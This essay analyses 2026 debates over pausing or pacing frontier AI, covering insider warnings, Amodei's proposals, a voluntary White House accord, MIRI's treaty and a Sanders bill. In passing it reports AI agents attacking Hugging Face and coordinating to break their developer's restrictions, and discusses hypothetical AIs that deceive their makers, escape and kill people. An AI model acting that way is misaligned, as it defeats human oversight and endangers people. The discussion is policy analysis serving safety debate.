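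Mowshowitz welcomed the warning but pointed out that OpenAI was prioritising the development that its chief scientist, Pachocki, was worried about. Pachocki wrote that the company could have made its models better at mathematical research but chose not to prioritise this, because it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. One defence is that an AI that can do alignment research may be the best hope of making its successors safe. But, as Mowshowitz says, the abilities to improve alignment and to improve capabilities look very similar, and an AI that can do the first can probably do the second.

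Dean Ball, who had criticized the 2025 superintelligence statement and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also published an essay at about the same time. He described AI agents with no owner that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Axios quotes him as saying that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a thread of seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, though they chose milder words for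 the press.

Coxon gave a different explanation for why people at each company carried on. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He thought no private company should take that gamble. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. He was less hopeful about the rest of the world, and wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is roughly a pause.

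Two of Coxon's former colleagues then backed, under their own names, the claim that people at the company were secretly frightened. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger replied, before giving the figure of more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that the company had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced models, added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned.

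Axios reported the exchange the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, with an unusual note from the editors. They called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought members of Congress and federal officials needed to know about them. They argued that it would be reckless to ignore the warnings because people inside these companies see models the public has not seen.

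Insiders have evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as the internal results Pachocki mentioned, and this is a good reason to listen to them about how fast capabilities are growing. It is a weaker reason to accept their figures for extinction risk, which depends on systems that even they have not seen. The replies from Hubinger and Marks show that people at Anthropic sincerely hold these views, but not whether the views are right or what the companies stand to gain from airing them.

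### The chief executives agree

In his essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own failure.

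His plan would put outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinate the companies in democratic countries, and then try to bring in the rest of the world. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

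Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Anthropic's CEO the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed him. The heads of four competing companies, each of whom had signed one of the 2023 texts, now publicly supported slowing AI development.

Agreeing with Amodei required very little of them. The only step in the essay that a company could take by itself was to let in the evaluators, and Amodei committed only Anthropic to it, while asking governments to require it of the others. The later steps, which would actually limit the speed of progress, depended on what competitors did, and some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without the government's help. An executive could therefore endorse the whole essay in good faith without slowing down. Hassabis had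 held much the same position since before the essay. In July, a Google researcher who signed the employees' statement had named him among the leaders who publicly supported "the ability to slow down".

Reporters quickly saw the difficulty of turning agreement on AI safety into action. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) continues "Putting it into practice is harder". In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), Cheng asked whether the move was really a turning point and pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

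Two weeks later, OpenAI showed little sign of a pause. On 29 September it used its annual developer conference to launch a personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman did say he would delay selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

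By then the subject had spread beyond the technology press. TheWrap, which ran both Murphy's report and Cheng's analysis, mainly covers entertainment, and The American Conservative is a political magazine. The warning also appeared in a leaked prospectus cited by Basu, in which Anthropic told potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

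### What the reports changed

Most headlines about the chief executives accurately described a call to slow down. Murphy's used the word "slow", and others included *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) and *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). But three days before Amodei's essay, Axios wrote that the companies were going full speed ahead "even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause". The article quoted three Anthropic researchers, none of whom asked for a pause in the quotes it printed. Coxon's thread mentioned a temporary ban that a global race might make necessary, but he had just left his company and was not speaking for it.

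Amodei clarified his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objected to the quoted sentence, because the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he was writing for, wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

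Hubinger's reply reached readers less accurately than Amodei's essay did. Its probability covered the next ten years, to 2036, and the plan Hubinger said was missing was for aligning superintelligence, not the models Anthropic was already selling. Axios quoted the reply in full but introduced it by saying that three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". That fits Coxon, who wrote of the end of the decade, and roughly fits Marks, but it shortens Hubinger's timeframe by about six years. If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

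The Next Web's summary of Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) left out the other limit. It said that Hubinger had agreed with Coxon and that "Anthropic has no plan yet". Someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had no idea how to control its existing chatbot. Axios did report, further down in its article, that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat and that the fear was about what would follow once AI could improve itself.

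Other, smaller changes went in the same direction. In Fortune's headline, Pachocki said he "hopes for a slowdown", but in the page's browser title he called for one. Cheng's headline asked whether the companies' move was a turning point, but the page's browser title was "Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Slowing Down AI Progress", which implied they already were. OpenAI's own one-line description of Pachocki's essay erred the other way by leaving out slowing down, though it mentioned his call for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

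Someone who followed the story through headlines and summaries would have wrongly concluded that the companies wanted a pause and had begun to slow down. They would also have thought that the companies' staff expected extinction by 2030, when the staff had written only that it could happen by then. The full texts were easily available online, and none of this amounts to a campaign of distortion.

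### Washington's answer

The Trump administration had rejected a pause before Amodei published anything. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. The employees' statement and Pachocki's essay had both called for international coordination, which is meant to address the problem Bessent raised, rather than for the United States to stop alone. Whether coordination could solve that problem is a harder question, but most of the people in the news that week had not asked for the unilateral pause Bessent was rejecting.

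Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, did not object to the warnings but doubted the companies would act on them. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, and wrote that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

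President Trump responded on 29 September by launching an AI-powered website for federal services and vowing not to "stifle" the technology. Later that day he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This is likely to cause confusion for years, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something that nobody has yet built, while official American usage now applies it to every AI product on the market.

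So the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed that day, is about ordinary frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman, on a day when Altman was giving the keynote at the developer conference. The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight, which Mascellino sets out:

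1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
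4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The passage about hacking is an obvious response to that summer's incidents. If every company did all four things properly, another attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be less likely. The outside auditor is a weaker version of the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, who would have continuing, employee-like access, report incidents, and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

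The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves, and he compared it to a constitution. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they set no date for doing so and named no event that would trigger it.

After the accord, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", according to Basu. In an essay seventeen days earlier, Amodei had asked for limits on how fast companies improve their models, but a company could satisfy all four layers of the accord while training new models as fast as its computers allowed.

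## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Under the White House accord, six companies may keep building stronger AI systems as fast as they like, provided they monitor those systems. People who want development to stop object that nobody should build superintelligence before someone knows how to control it, and they say nobody does yet. Some of them believe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Others believe only that it might, and that no company has the right to take that chance. Much of the published criticism addresses the claim of near-certainty and does not answer the more modest view.

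### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that human extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In that case, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They are not worried about the systems that existed when they wrote the book. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) explain and test the argument at length. Both reviewers take the danger seriously, but neither accepts that extinction is nearly certain.

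The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour, so nobody can find a goal in a model's billions of numbers or write one in. Training rewards whatever behaviour reliably gets results, so the system still ends up acting as if it wanted things, as a chess engine acts as if it wanted to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from the ones its developers intended. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured humans who left many descendants. Yet people want ice cream, status or a quiet life, and many use contraception. Nobody could have predicted this from the process that produced it. Alexander retells their book's example of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In others, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills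 the human ones, or finds that strings of nonsense satisfy it better than any conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real outcome to be stranger than any of these.

People could survive such mistakes if they were able to notice and fix them. But Mink would tell its makers what they wanted to hear while they could still retrain it, and act on its real preferences only when they could no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would then have no chance. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had thought of. They compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" meeting a modern army.

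Developers would therefore have to get the goals right beforehand. The book compares this to three hard fields of engineering: space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for a single gap. Engineers in those fields have learned from their failures, but a failure here would leave no survivors to learn from it. Since no existing method is good enough to succeed on the first attempt, the authors conclude that the whole world has to stop trying.

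Alexander puts MIRI's probability of extinction at around 95% to 99%, and his own at less than 25%. If extinction requires that a system's goals turn out badly, that nobody corrects them in time, and that the system then wins, each step has to be about 98% likely, given the ones before it, for the overall probability to reach 95%. Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle any of the three.

### Are bad goals the default?

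It is hard to dispute that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 went after targets nobody had given them. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the much stronger claim that almost any superintelligence built with present methods would have goals incompatible with human survival.

Kraus objects that AI developers can stop, check how things are going, set clever tests and change course, whereas nobody could do this with natural selection. Developers also have to sell something useful and obey the law. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but they list ways in which it is harder than managing nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and that one could equally say that nuclear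 weapons descend from lethal explosives while superintelligence would descend from fairly harmless chat assistants.

That reply was stronger in December 2025, when Kraus made it, than it is now. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Being able to check on a system helps only if someone does it in time. Still, evolution shows that training for one thing can produce another, but not how often this happens or how bad the result is. The example is a good reason to think a superintelligence could easily have dangerous goals, but it gives little support for putting the chance at 98%.

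Kraus is optimistic mainly because AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too clever to trust, and that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this rather bold. An AI might well be capable enough to have useful ideas without being capable of killing everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule that out.

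### Is there only one attempt?

Some AI system would be the first that could defeat humanity, and if it did, nobody would get another try. The danger depends on how much developers could learn from the weaker systems that came before it. Yudkowsky and Soares think they could learn very little, because an AI that is safe to test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had worked on Earth.

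Both reviewers ask why the break should be so abrupt. If each generation is somewhat stronger than the last, developers can use each one to study and improve the next, and they get many attempts at most of the problem. Kraus guesses that the authors expect a sudden jump like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Alexander has argued with them about this before and writes that he still doesn't understand why they believe it.

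Alexander also thinks the book's main story assumes the jump instead of defending it. In the story, an AI called Sable uses a new technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on many chips at once. It steals a copy of itself, spreads a disease that causes cancer, and gains enormous computing power because people need its help with the cures. Alexander objects that the technique is made up and happens to justify every point on which the authors disagree with more moderate people.

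Kraus found it implausible that the world would sleepwalk into superintelligence without any visible disruption, as it does in the story. He was right about that, since the Hugging Face attack alarmed both the companies and the public. Yudkowsky and Soares had a reply ready: "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". The response so far has been a one-page voluntary accord, which is some evidence for their view.

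A gradual path might not be safe either. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or slowly as people lose power to AI systems. The slow version involves no single decisive attempt, so Kraus's and Alexander's objections to the sudden jump do not apply to it.

### Why 10% may be enough

Someone can think extinction is far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do and still want a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, although they work at MIRI themselves. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," they write. Governments require the nuclear industry and others to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. With 8.3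 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths, excluding future generations.

The other half of the argument is about consent. Mountain climbers accept danger for themselves, but an AI company would be exposing everyone on Earth to danger, including people who have never heard of the company. Jacob Coxon's complaint that the companies were "gambling with our lives" does not depend on the exact odds. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence made consent a condition, requiring "strong public buy-in".

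The argument for stopping doesn't require the book's premises to be nearly certain. A reader who gives a 50% chance to each of the three steps (bad goals, no correction in time, and a victory for the AI) thinks humanity will probably be fine, but still arrives at a 12.5% chance of extinction. To answer the argument, a critic would have to show that the risk is far smaller, or that a risk of this size can be worth taking.

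But a supporter who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has more to prove than Yudkowsky does. If building superintelligence means near-certain death, almost any alternative is better. At 10%, there is a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone and perhaps does a great deal of good, so the downsides of a ban matter. Scher and colleagues list several, including lost benefits, harm to markets, the loss of the American lead and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think racing ahead carries the greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. Supporters also have to show that milder measures would not be enough. Krueger writes that other measures may reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level". Supporters need that claim, but he does not defend it there.

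Alexander points out that people have also warned that falling sperm counts, falling birth rates or dying insects could bring disaster, and that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that any given warning is wrong. A society that acted on every such warning would have made drastic changes dozens of times. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But ignoring every warning is also a mistake, as it was in early 2020, when the media played down Covid until it had spread. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most of these, partly because nobody could react after the event, but he offers no rule for deciding which warnings to act on.

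The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, for a similar reason. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from parts that have failed before, but the 10% for AI is a judgement about something that has never existed. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. The median in the largest survey they cite was 5% on its broadest question, which covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The consent argument would still hold at 5%, but it would be much weaker if the figure were one in a million.

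### What MIRI's treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would limit the size of training runs, which developers measure by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
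- Further training of a finished model could not exceed 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of that. It is also far below the limit in the 2023 pause letter, but people could keep using existing models.

Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At their rated speed, 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not exceed it quickly.

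The most intrusive part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a ban on some research. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations could match one of 10²⁴ today, and it would be too small to need monitoring. They would therefore forbid research into more efficient training and more capable general systems, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

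The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but that nobody can know in advance whether it would be long enough. A country could withdraw with a year's notice. If a government or group were building superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Critics have accused Yudkowsky of wanting to start nuclear wars over data centres. Alexander considers that unfair, since arms control usually has force behind it, but he also reports that the book calls for the coalition to bomb a rogue state's data centres even if that state threatened nuclear retaliation.

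Scher and colleagues know that no government is ready to sign. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a promise between the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then moving on to joint tests of inspection methods.

The delay may already have made their draft too weak. They wanted to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that, controlling training is not enough. Governments would also have to control what people do with existing models, which would be much more invasive. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its agents did more research work than its human researchers.

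### What politicians and campaigners want

Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", which would stop the models that companies are working on now. He said so two days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, quotes Krueger welcoming such calls but saying that they do not go "far enough, fast enough". In January, Krueger had written that extinction "could be more likely than not".

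Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former British minister, makes a narrower proposal in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026). He asks the United Kingdom to lead the way to an international moratorium on superintelligence, citing the country's part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, and its early rules on in vitro fertilisation. The article's introductory line describes "a pause on the development of the world's most advanced AI models", but Hunt proposes "targeted regulation" for the most powerful models and a moratorium only for superintelligence.

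The campaign groups divide in much the same way. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. ControlAI, a London group that mainly lobbies politicians, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Hunt names ControlAI as an ally.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The headline of Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is broader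 than the bill, which would leave most AI work alone.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the definition Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A lawyer could plausibly argue that models already on sale meet the summary's definition. If the argument succeeded, the new department would have to supervise their destruction.

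Two of the bill's supporters inside AI companies back it for different reasons. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the bill as introduced on 3 September, when Sanders's office was still calling it "forthcoming". Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

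Sanders had already introduced a separate bill in March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It went to the Commerce Committee. As Gizmodo explains, those laws would also have to keep data centres from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change, so the halt could continue for reasons unrelated to extinction.

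Sanders also accuses the companies of breaking their own promises. A letter from his Senate office quotes Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as having said they would pause or stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The quotations are fair, but a company has broken its promise only if its models became that dangerous and it did not pause or stop. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026.

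### Who would decide that AI is safe

Stopping until AI is safe requires someone to judge when it is. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The record would have to come from weaker systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, success with those systems would reveal little about the first one powerful enough to defeat humanity, and if humans cannot tell a good solution from a bad one, a consensus would be weak evidence of safety. As Alexander reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares would use the decades of a pause to make people more intelligent, then have those people work on the problem. Supporters who put the risk of extinction at 10% have an easier standard to meet, because they need only a risk low enough for the public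 to accept, rather than proof of safety.

Advocates also disagree about who would vote. In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council and would have to agree on everything, so either could keep the ban in place for ever. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, instead has a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could vote to raise the limits on training, even if the United States and China both objected.

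Under Sanders's bill, the new department would write the rules that end the pause, and its board of AI experts could only advise. A president who wanted a short pause could appoint someone to write the rules quickly. But lifting the ban on superintelligence would require Congress to pass another law, however good the evidence of safety became.

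## The case for slowing down without stopping

Sanders's bill and MIRI's treaty would stop development until somebody decided it was safe to resume. Dario Amodei would let companies continue, but no faster than they can make each new model safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would slow them far more and would accept a short pause. Neither Amodei's plan nor the forecasting group's depends on a particular p(doom). Amodei rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because he thinks developers and governments can change the odds.

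### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerged by itself from enough data and computing power. If every company in the democracies held back, he said, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology was worth too much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement. He also disliked what he called doomerism, which included the belief that disaster is inevitable. He considered that belief false and self-fulfilling.

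By June, Amodei wanted the government to do more. He wrote that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices had "felt like all that was possible" but were not enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could threaten banks and infrastructure. He asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted the government to control which models companies could use, but had not yet asked it to control how fast models improved.

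That came in September, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are good reasons to want a slowdown, but neither resolves his objection from January, that other governments would be hard to persuade and an agreement hard to enforce.

Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it is an argument against pausing alone. It doesn't show that a joint pause is impossible. The third reason matters most, because someone who thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely has little reason to prefer slower training to none.

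### Three steps, starting inside the companies

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who would check that a company kept its safety promises. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers embedding them the key step for verification, since competitors who agreed to slow down would otherwise have to trust one another to do so.

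In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

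METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the two developments that changed Amodei's mind. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

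*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its own question with "No" a month before the arrangement began. METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks fails on this last point, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. A law could fix that by making access compulsory. It would be harder to find enough evaluators who understand frontier models and have no friends at the companies.

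The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The word "unchecked" suggests that a company could still move quickly if evaluators were satisfied with its precautions. Such agreements would need governments' help.

A coalition of democracies would leave out most of the people at risk. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this objection to Amodei's earlier proposals, arguing that if the danger is as large as he says, governance must extend beyond the coalition. The institute wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification, and wants a body with wider legitimacy to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. That would be fairer but would probably take years, and Amodei was worried about what AI agents could do within 6 to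 12 months.

The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, "to the extent this is possible". The United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

China is also the weak point in his timetable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but hopes slowing down could provide an extra year or two. If the Americans slowed by that much and the Chinese did not, the lead would disappear. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or measures that slow it down without one. Amodei would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad,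 protect American models from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Five rules for Congress

Amodei's November essay turns the plan into an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

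1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company.
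3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The fourth rule is the most specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts the proposed wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes six months to build, and work on the next cannot begin until the newest model is allowed to help, a 90-day wait would make each cycle about 50% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

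Amodei has two ideas for the fifth rule, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). One is to limit the computing power companies use for AI research. The other is to block them from training or deploying a stronger model until their safeguards have improved to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Congress could give the decision to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body. So although Amodei opposes a general pause, he would let the government impose one on a particular company or model.

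Much would depend on how the law defined an unacceptable risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold is high for ordinary product safety but far below extinction, so a regulator could act on the danger of a single large accident without having to decide whether AI might kill everyone.

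Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Both provisions limit what the industry would get in return, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as a way for Anthropic to replace stronger state rules with weak federal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with both points.

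The proposed law partly answers an objection to the September plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had asked why the AI industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that refused to go along could endanger everybody.

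### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security research can go ahead. In the six-month example above, this would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and might extend it. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

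The company also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The extra year or two he hopes for, however, is at least eight times as long.

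Some reports confused this delay with other measures. Fortune's headline and Johnson's opening sentence said that Anthropic was pausing the release of its next or latest model, but the six-week delay applies to the start of training. Anthropic had also recently held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had restricted its own staff's use of one model during further testing.

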